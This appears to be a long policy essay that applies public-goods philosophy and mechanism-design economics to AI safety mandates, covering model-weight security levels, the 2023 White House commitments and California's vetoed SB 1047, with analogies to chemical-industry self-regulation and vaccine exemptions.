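One reply is to classify benefits instead of the means of supplying them. A lighthouse is a means, and the benefit is that sailors know where they are. Perhaps justice requires the benefit and leaves the government free to choose between lighthouses, satellite navigation and foghorns. Bieber and de Jongh see some appeal in this, but point out that a government still has to buy something in particular. What it buys may also serve optional purposes, and then the rules for essential goods cannot determine who should pay for all of it. The benefit also comes in degrees, since a navigation system can be more or less precise and reliable.

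Their answer is convincing for anyone who writes budgets or statutes. Classifying benefits is still useful, because it identifies the needs a government may not neglect while leaving room to argue about how to meet them. A regulator can similarly require a result and let each company choose how to reach it.

### What is left of the holdout's complaint

Bieber and de Jongh draw two conclusions that are in tension. The first is that holdouts have fewer valid complaints than philosophers had assumed. A hermit may get nothing from the city park, but other people need it for their health, so he cannot validly object to paying something toward it. The same reply applies to most public goods, because most serve basic needs to some extent. Only a few, such as fireworks, are clearly optional.

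This conclusion applies only to the part of the spending that is essential. If only a tenth of what a city spends on its parks improves people's health, the hermit can still object to the other nine-tenths. The state would have to show how much of the spending is essential, which the specification problem makes difficult.

The other conclusion favours the holdout. Bieber and de Jongh think a tax for an essential good can still treat an honest holdout, such as the pacifist, unfairly. Earlier writers tended to assume that coercion is justified once a good counts as essential, and that only the gains from discretionary goods raise a separate question of fairness. A holdout can also object if the state meets a basic need with an unnecessarily expensive set of goods. Whether the state may compel someone therefore depends partly on how it divides the costs.

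Bicycle lanes show why essential and discretionary uses are difficult to separate. Some people ride to work because they can't afford other transport, while others ride for fun. In principle, the state could pay for the commuting from general taxation and charge leisure riders for the rest, but finding out why each person was cycling would be expensive and intrusive. The uses are easier to separate at swimming pools. Children usually get in free for school lessons, because swimming is a vital skill, but a family pays to hold a birthday party there. Bieber and de Jongh think governments should try to approximate this kind of fairness, though they doubt that officials will often achieve it precisely.

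### Fair prices and free WiFi

Patten agrees that the boundary between essential and discretionary goods is contested, but he is strict about what counts as essential. He would not count public fireworks, even if they make people patriotic, patriotic people feel more solidarity, and just institutions depend on solidarity. He compares this argument for funding fireworks to the reasons we sometimes have for giving in to kidnappers. It may be prudent to please citizens who would otherwise stop supporting the welfare state, but their threat does not make fireworks a requirement of justice.

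He allows the state more latitude with goods that remain discretionary. In one of his examples, a good costs $100 and three people value it at $75, $35 and nothing. Charging them $70, $30 and nothing leaves nobody worse off, so everyone should agree. But as Samuelson pointed out, people in a large population have a reason to understate what the good is worth to them.

Voluntary payment therefore makes shared goods too expensive for the people who honestly want them. Patten compares it with a scheme in which a majority decides and everyone pays an equal share. In the example each person would pay about $33, so the third would pay that for nothing. Neither scheme is fair to everyone, and he weighs them case by case. Compulsion becomes easier to justify as free riding and assurance problems grow and as they raise the price more for willing contributors. It becomes harder to justify as more people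 get little or nothing from the good and as those people have to pay more. Patten does not say how to weigh these factors, so two people could apply his test to the same tax and disagree.

Like Klosko's presumption, his argument concerns human lives, so it is hard to apply to AI firms. A developer that wants its rivals to help pay for safety research may instead have a good economic argument.

In *Concerning Publicized Goods*, Baltzly (2020) worries more about how much the label "public good" can justify. A company can easily refuse WiFi to people who do not pay, so WiFi is excludable. Guaranteed universal access to WiFi excludes nobody, and any government can create it by passing a law. Baltzly calls the result a publicized good and argues that many familiar examples of public goods belong in this category. A private owner could fence a park and charge for entry, and unemployment insurance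 could pay only those who had bought a policy. Clean air is different because nobody can easily keep a neighbour from breathing it.

If almost anything can become a public good by law, it is circular to argue that the state should supply something because it is a public good. Economists usually answer that the state should supply only goods whose benefits exceed their costs. Baltzly replies that officials would have to run this test on guaranteed access to every product now on sale and every feasible product not yet sold. No government could finish the calculation. He concludes that being a public good only makes something eligible for state provision, and that its supporters must still show why the state should provide it.

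A state can also publicize a good by guaranteeing that everyone consumes it, as when it makes vaccination compulsory to protect the whole population. AI legislation could do the same, although Baltzly does not discuss it. A legislature could make almost any service, such as an audit or a training course, universal and then call the result a public good. Baltzly's warning is useful here because that label would not show that the service prevents any harm. Bieber and de Jongh are less troubled by how easily governments can publicize goods, and suggest that it may be an advantage when it helps to meet the demands of justice.

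### Protecting model weights from theft

These philosophers' arguments, though not written about AI, can be applied to a widely discussed measure, the protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds. A thief who copied them could acquire many of the model's capabilities without the billions of dollars that training can cost, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), and could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Many safeguards are part of the weights, but a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted copy, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains.

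If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, protecting its weights serves the basic need for physical security, mostly that of people who have nothing to do with the company. The same measures protect the developer's investment and its country's technological lead. Weight security, like a bicycle lane, therefore serves both essential and optional purposes.

Whether protecting a model from theft is essential depends first on what the model can do. If a model can only write poetry, its theft hurts hardly anyone but its owner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that the whole industry increase protection as models become more capable. The policy refers to a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises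 as follows.

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. If a model could replace the rare specialists who can develop new ones, the company thinks developers would probably need something close to level 4.

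Somebody has to decide when a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Under an earlier version of the policy, crossing one would have triggered very costly precautions or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* discusses the concern that this gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. A mandate that relied on developers' own assessments would give all of them the same incentive. A free rider could understate what its model can do, without having to pretend to dislike security.

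The need for weight security also depends on what other protections are in place. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that US agencies had accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Securing the weights does not prevent this, so a developer would also have to watch for customers who collect answers to train other models.

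Guarding a closed model does much less for the public once anyone can download one that is just as dangerous, although it still protects the owner's business. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, says it trails the best closed models overall but outperforms some of them on certain tasks. The availability of open models would not excuse a developer from guarding a closed model that is well ahead of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are more capable on average, and warns that stolen ones would pose risks similar to those of open models, potentially without any of the mitigations.

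Safety rules for other companies can reduce the protection each company needs. Anthropic argues that developers covered by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, and would need to defend only against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime.

How strong the protection should be is a specification problem. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A developer might sincerely accept level 3 and still think level 5 excessive. It could note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only moderately reassuring,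 since a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

The highest security level would change how a laboratory works. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft standard keeps the models on a network with no outside connections. Any system with direct access to the weights is kept in an additional enclave inside a single facility, and physical limits on bandwidth restrict how much data can leave. These restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites.

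Some of this work takes years, because companies have to construct secure buildings and persuade chipmakers to redesign hardware. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want laboratories to prepare now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Like an army stockpiling ammunition, a company that prepares this way pays early for protection it may never need, and well-informed people can disagree about how much to buy. European law already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to guard them against theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an accompanying code under which measures should be proportionate to foreseeable threats, so much of this disagreement has to be settled case by case.

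The cost is easiest to justify at the lower security levels. A developer already has a commercial reason to stop criminals from stealing a model that cost billions, so it has little reason to object if the law requires level 3. Level 5 is meant to stop the world's best-equipped intelligence services, and most businesses rely on the state for that kind of defence. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Responding to the Financial Times report, Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together.

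If the state shared the cost of level 5, it would have a stronger case against a developer that refused to comply. But it might not owe the developer a subsidy, because the developer, like a polluter, created the danger.

### Four questions for an AI mandate

Bieber and de Jongh's arguments suggest four questions a state should be able to answer before it compels an honest holdout to take a safety measure, although they do not offer a test for legislation themselves.

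1. **Which basic need does the measure protect?** Protection from mass-casualty weapons is a clear answer. "Confidence in the industry" is too loose, much as patriotism was in the case of fireworks.
2. **Is the measure necessary, given what else is in place?** The answer can change when models improve, when a rival publishes its weights, or when another law already deals with the danger.
3. **Is this form and amount necessary?** A developer can share the aim and still object to the method, the strength or the deadline.
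4. **Does the law share the cost fairly?** Even a developer that has to comply may have a claim to more time, public help or a lighter version of the duty.

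## Chemical plants, AI pledges and vaccination: what happens when firms or people can opt out

A developer that asks for a lighter duty may be an honest holdout or a free rider, and an official can't tell which by asking. Economists have found a way, at least in theory, to reward honest answers. The practical evidence comes mainly from an American chemical industry programme, the promises AI companies made in 2023, and school vaccination laws.

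### A rule that rewards the truth

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes this as a problem that nearly every society faces. Farmers have to share the cost of a drainage system, and adult siblings have to share the care of their parents. All of them have a reason to give the false signals that Samuelson described.

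Suppose three developers are considering a shared $30 million laboratory for testing models. It is worth $16 million to Firm A, $12 million to Firm B and $8 million to Firm C, or $36 million altogether, so they should build it. If the state asks each firm what the laboratory is worth to it and divides the cost in proportion to the answers, Firm C pays about $6.7 million if it answers honestly. If it says $3 million instead, the reported total is still $31 million, so the project goes ahead and Firm C pays only $2.9 million. The other two firms can also save money by understating, but if all three understate by as much as Firm C did, the total falls below the cost and the laboratory isn't built.

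An equal split creates a different problem, because Firm C would pay 10 for a laboratory worth only 8 to it. Firm C would therefore claim to value the laboratory at 0, which would lower the total reported value to 28 and stop the project. Firm A has the opposite incentive and would exaggerate. In *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods*, Spiegel uses a two-person version to show that an equal split produces honest reports only if both people value the good equally.

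Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves solved this in the early 1970s. In the simplest version of their rule, the project goes ahead if the values the firms report add up to more than its cost. Each firm then pays the cost minus the total the other firms reported.

| Firm | Value to the firm | Total the others report | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 24 | 30 − 24 = 6 | 6 |
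| C | 8 | 28 | 30 − 28 = 2 | 6 |

Firm C's bill is not calculated from its own report, which affects only whether the project goes ahead. If it reports a value of 3, it still pays 2. If it reports 0, the project fails and it loses a gain of 6. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because a firm that valued the laboratory at 1 but reported 8 would pay 2 for something worth 1. Every firm's gain equals the net gain of the whole group, 36 − 30, so no firm can profit by distorting the decision.

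The rule also compensates honest holdouts. If Firm A valued the laboratory at 20, Firm B at 16 and Firm C at nothing, the state would pay 6 to Firm C. Unlike a simple promise of compensation, the rule would not let a firm that secretly wanted the laboratory get a larger payment by posing as a holdout.

### Why regulators rarely use it

The three payments in the table add up to 18, so the state has to cover the other 12. Other versions of the rule collect too much, and the state cannot return the surplus to the firms without giving them a new reason to misreport. These imbalances tend to shrink when many people take part, but that helps little when there are only three developers.

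Firms can also collude. If Firms B and C each agree to add 10 to their reports, each takes 10 off the other's bill, and the state pays both to accept the laboratory. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, finds a similar weakness in auctions that use a related rule. He knew of nobody who had used the general process in real commerce.

Rothkopf also objects that businesses dislike revealing what something is worth to them. In his example, a builder truthfully bids $100 million for a government contract and receives $150 million, because that was the next-lowest bid. The unions, banks and licensing boards it must then deal with all know it has $50 million to spare. An AI developer might have similar worries, because if it placed a high value on a safety measure, a lawyer could use that to argue that it knew its models were dangerous. Firms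 may also be unable to pay what something is worth to them. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a radio spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million.

Later economists found a version that balances the budget, but some participants would rather opt out, so it works only if the state makes everyone join. Requiring unanimous consent is worse because, under mild conditions, the chance that everyone agrees to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove this in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests this may help explain why English villages drained their marshes and enclosed their fields much earlier than French ones, which required unanimity.

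A more basic difficulty for AI is that the rule leaves out the people a dangerous model might injure. The state could add a figure on their behalf, but that is the figure a sceptical developer would dispute.

The state could instead ask people what a good is worth to them without charging them for it. That removes their reason to lie but also their reason to think hard about the answer. Anomaly cites a survey in which some people said they would pay more to protect three wilderness areas one at a time than to protect all three together.

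People may also lie less than the theory suggests. Schneider and Pommerehne (1981), in *Free Riding and Collective Action*, ran an experiment on 47 economics students in Zurich without their knowledge. A woman posing as a publisher's representative offered them early copies of their professor's textbook, which would help them prepare for their final exams. The students first bid for ten copies, which showed roughly what the book was worth to them. Next, every student would get a copy if they and students elsewhere together raised 4,200 Swiss francs. Finally, the experimenters announced that a foundation would cover any shortfall, so a student could get the book by offering half a franc. The students did free ride, but only modestly, and their average offer was clearly above zero at every stage. A company spending its shareholders' money may be less generous than these students, but an official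 should not assume that everyone who could free ride will.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is an example of companies promising to behave well without anyone punishing them for failing. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each firm chose its own pollution targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but for years it expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

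King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To measure pollution, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

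Firms that were dirty for their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members could have wrongly concluded that the programme worked.

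King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one, so both benefited from the programme's good name, and firms with poor records had the most to gain. They contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose own safety body could rely on a government regulator to punish plants that ignored it. They also admit that members may have seemed to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

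Later research on pollution was less favourable still. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that chose to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Over the same years, however, the programme seems to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. This is possibly because a plant's owner bears much of the loss from an explosion, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

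The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the industry began to regulate itself.

From 2005 the association made members hire outside certifiers. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities. A certificate alone may not change much if a firm loses nothing by failing to earn it. King still thinks outside checks are important. He writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry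 Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often have them, but also need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that its members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39 per cent since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

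Membership in Responsible Care was therefore a poor guide to which firms took pollution seriously. Joining required very little of a careless firm, and some companies that stayed out were cleaner than those that joined. A regulator could easily misjudge AI developers in the same way if it treats signing a pledge as evidence of good faith, or refusing to sign as evidence of free riding.

### The White House commitments of 2023

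In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

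Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the commitment. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

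The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. The six in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41 per cent. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Part of the commitments | Companies, out of 16, that scored a point |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
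| Report uses for which a model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share non-public risk information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the list | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promise to protect model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give it as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the higher figure cannot be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks on the three questions, so the average could not exceed 21 per cent.

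Free-rider theory would predict much of this pattern. Every company describes what its models can do, which helps to sell them, while few show that they do what mainly benefits others. But the scores measure disclosure, and a company may guard its weights carefully without saying how. Some promises also made little sense for the firms that signed them, such as weight security for companies that largely do not develop models. A zero may therefore reflect free riding, secrecy or an irrelevant promise. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is high partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically.

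In 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to meet their White House commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade eight companies on a wider range of safety practices, and none received more than a C+. The institute did not use the White House list, so its grades cannot show whether companies kept those commitments any better in 2025.

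Unlike King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, none of these assessments compares the signatories with similar companies that never signed, so they cannot show whether the commitments changed anything.

### Vaccine exemptions

American states have long required certain vaccinations before a child starts school, and most have let parents refuse on religious or personal grounds. A parent who refuses may be free riding on other families' vaccinations, which help protect her child from outbreaks, or she may sincerely think the vaccine is dangerous. Anomaly recalls that after a small British study, since retracted, linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, thousands of parents refused it and some children died as a result.

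States have also differed in how hard they make it to refuse. Some required only a parent's signature on a form, while others required a notarised statement or a letter in the parent's own words. The epidemiologist Saad Omer and colleagues compared these states in the medical journal JAMA in 2006. Between 1991 and 2004, exemptions stayed at around 1 per cent of children in states that accepted only religious objections, but rose from about 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent in states that also accepted personal beliefs. After adjusting for demographic differences, the researchers found about 50 per cent more whooping cough in states that granted exemptions easily. Omer's group later found that, from 2005 to 2011, exemption rates were more than twice as high in states with easy procedures as in states with difficult ones.

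States where many parents doubt vaccines may also pass lenient laws, so these comparisons do not prove that easy procedures cause exemptions. Changes within a single state are better evidence. In 2011 Washington began requiring parents to discuss vaccination with a health professional before claiming an exemption, and the exemption rate fell by about 40 per cent. One conversation takes little effort, so many of the parents who stopped claiming exemptions probably had no strong objection, although the conversation may have changed some minds.

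California went further and ended all non-medical exemptions from 2016. The share of children starting kindergarten with all their required vaccines rose from about 93 to nearly 96 per cent in a year. Some of the increase came from schools becoming stricter about children who had enrolled before finishing their vaccinations. Medical exemptions rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 per cent in the same year, and they rose most where personal exemptions had been common. Some parents seem to have found doctors willing to sign exemptions. In 2019 the legislature gave state officials the power to review doctors' exemptions.

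The ban protected more children, but because it applied to all the parents, we cannot infer from it how many had been sincere. Washington's rule is better evidence of sincerity because it still let parents opt out but made opting out more burdensome.

### Three ways to screen objectors

We can apply Washington's method to the five developers from the beginning. The measure costs a firm 10 and is worth 4 to a firm that values it. A free rider values the measure, so an exemption saves it 6, while an honest holdout doesn't and saves the full 10. If the state exempts any firm that accepts a burden of 8, the free rider will comply, because the burden exceeds its savings, and the holdout will take the exemption. Any burden between 6 and 10 would separate them.

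However, this leaves the holdout only 2 better off than under a plain mandate. If the burden is just paperwork, the five firms gain 16 in total, compared with 30 if the state compels everyone. The state also has to guess both values well enough to set the burden between them.

The burden is easier to defend if it does some good. The Nobel Prize's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* draws a general lesson from pollution control: regulators should induce companies that claim high clean-up costs to keep their activity low, because otherwise every company would make that claim. Similarly, a developer that says a safety test is too costly could accept a limit on how powerful a model it trains or how widely it sells the model. The limit would deter firms that wanted the exemption in order to overtake rivals, and reduce the danger from firms that were sincere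 but mistaken.

Requiring a substitute contribution also makes the burden of opting out useful to others. Several countries have let conscientious objectors do civilian service instead of military service, sometimes for longer than conscripts serve. A developer that rejected a particular test could similarly pay for independent research instead. If the holdout's 8 went towards something the other firms valued at 8, the total gain would be 24 instead of 16. But a substitute doesn't work for a weakest-link good such as protecting dangerous models from theft.

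The state can also ask an objecting developer for evidence. Klosko tests sincerity by asking how an objector would cope without the good. This test is hard to apply to a parent but somewhat easier to apply to a company, because companies leave records. An official could compare what a developer says about a risk with what it tells its insurers and investors, and what it spends on similar protection for its own trade secrets. Someone other than the objector should judge the evidence, as California learned from its medical exemptions. A developer that can prove a different method is equally safe has a stronger case, because it is asking for a variance rather than permission to do nothing.

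All three devices are better at detecting insincerity than error. A developer that is sure its model is harmless, but is mistaken, will accept the burden, pay for the substitute and hand over honest records, so the state still has to decide whether the danger is real.

### From parents to firms

The vaccination studies indicate that the number of objectors depends partly on how easy it is to object, and this probably applies to companies too. California's experience shows that when a state closes one exemption, some people will look for another. Similarly, a developer with good lawyers might reclassify a product as research or move the work to a subsidiary.

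The size of the effect does not carry over to AI developers. A notary's stamp or a required appointment can dissuade a busy parent with no strong view from seeking an exemption, but it would not deter a company that could save millions of dollars. To screen developers, the burden of opting out would have to increase with what they stand to gain. A single exempt frontier developer could also account for much of the danger a law is meant to reduce, whereas one more unvaccinated child usually adds little to the risk of an outbreak in a well-vaccinated town.

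Parents also have a claim that companies lack, because vaccination involves their children's bodies and sometimes their religious convictions. A state can therefore demand more of a company before it grants an exemption. But decades of evidence support the standard childhood vaccines, and few AI safety measures have comparable evidence, so an official has less reason to dismiss a developer's doubts than a parent's.

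Chemical companies are a closer match for AI developers than parents are. But King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law made every plant above a certain size report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the programme. They say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A state that lets AI developers opt out of a safety measure would need similar reports from all of them, including the exempt ones, to find out whether the exemptions caused harm.

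## California's vetoed bill of 2024: developers who believe the risk is small

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to take safety measures, with no exemption for those that thought the danger was not real. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and in 2025 the state enacted a narrower law, SB 53. The debate over SB 1047 is still useful because developers, investors and scientists publicly explained why they opposed it.

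### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also applied to developers that spent more than $10 million on a large adaptation of such a model.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a serious crime for a person. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

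| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that included tests |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and keep test records that others could use to repeat the tests |
| Every year | Review the protocol, hire an independent auditor (from 2026), and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance |
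| After a safety incident | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours |

A shutdown meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, on top of any damages.

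Each developer would have been the first to assess how dangerous its own model was. But a court could then have considered whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of firms that had similarly powerful models. A developer that thought the exercise was pointless would therefore have taken a legal risk by writing only a one-page protocol.

### Doubts about the danger and complaints about the law

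Fortune (2024) reported that the bill's critics included large technology companies, venture capital firms, open-source groups and well-known scientists such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Only some of these critics thought the risk was small.

According to VentureBeat, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, because they were inexperienced and wildly overestimated their employers' lead. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and said he thought people were mistaking a model's ability to sound intelligent for real intelligence. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, urged Newsom in Time not to give in to fear-mongering about "hypothetical harms". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat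 on the House Science Committee, was more careful, writing in a letter released by the committee's Democrats (2024) that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

The companies themselves mostly objected to the law. Meta did not repeat LeCun's argument. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that a Meta executive told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the company shared his aim of safe development but that the bill set "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". OpenAI (2024) also supported the aim, but argued that the federal government is better equipped to handle weapons risks and warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any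 provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, came closer to denying that the bill had any benefit. It called the benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because existing laws punish people who build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). This argument concerns what the bill would add to existing law and leaves open how large the danger is. It is also incomplete, because safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping attackers whom criminal penalties don't deter. Much of the firm's letter was about cost. The firm argued that start-ups would have to hire outside lawyers, who would tell them to list every conceivable risk until the lists were no longer informative.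 It also criticized the threat of perjury charges, which the legislature later removed.

Ng also objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its uses. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he wrote, and it makes more sense to regulate the blender. His comparison works for most uses of AI but is less convincing for the harms the bill covered. A bomb-maker can get a motor anywhere, but a model might give him expertise he could not get any other way. Brookings, a think tank, treats the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a genuine disagreement, but found that other critics had misrepresented the bill. For example, small start-ups and academics had no compliance duties.

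Anthropic (2024) accepted most of the bill. It told Newsom that serious misuse might be only one to three years away, and that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred, the ambiguous rules for auditors, and the short deadline for reporting incidents. It also pointed out that some companies had no safety protocol, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol.

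Few developers, then, presented themselves as honest holdouts. Most said that they wanted safe AI and disputed the form of the mandate, which is a specification problem. But a letter to a politician is weak evidence of what a company believes. A firm that thought the danger imaginary would gain little by saying so, and a free rider would also claim to share the goal. People within a company may also disagree. OpenAI opposed the bill, but some of its current and former employees were among the more than 100 people from leading AI companies who asked Newsom to sign it. Officials who wanted to test a company's sincerity would first have to decide whose beliefs to examine.

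### The veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also said that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

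The text of the bill partly supports him. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute, rising only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less to train. But that is as much a reason to widen the law as to veto it. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a large model could help someone make a pathogen even if most customers used it to write emails.

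### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

If a hermit refuses to pay for a city park, the other residents lose only his contribution, but a developer that skips a safeguard may expose people who have never used its products to an attack. The safeguard is mainly for those people, so the developer can't answer them by saying that it sees no benefit.

Schmidtz, who defends honest holdouts, accepts a similar limit on punishment. In his account of how a state could arise without consent, a victim may punish the person who wronged her but may not impose unnecessary risks on bystanders. As Klosko explains in his review of Schmidtz's book, she loses the right to punish if a state can do it with less risk to bystanders. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would let a state stop a developer from imposing unnecessary risks on outsiders, even if the developer sincerely believes the risk is small.

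The developer can reasonably reply that if the risk is imaginary, nobody is being harmed, and the argument depends on a premise that the developer denies. If this kind of reply always failed, anyone could restrict a neighbour's conduct just by alleging a danger. Someone who sincerely believes that phone masts cause cancer, for example, is not entitled to have them taken down.

In practice the two sides often disagree about how much a safeguard would lower the chance of disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million. If the disaster would cause $500 million of damage, the lowest figure in the bill, the safeguard is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 2 percentage points. If the disaster would be 100 times as costly, a reduction of 0.02 points is enough. In that case, a developer who estimates the reduction at 0.01 points will consider the safeguard a waste,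 while an official who estimates it at 0.05 will think it well worth the money. Nobody has the data to measure such a small difference for an event that has never happened.

### Who may judge the risk

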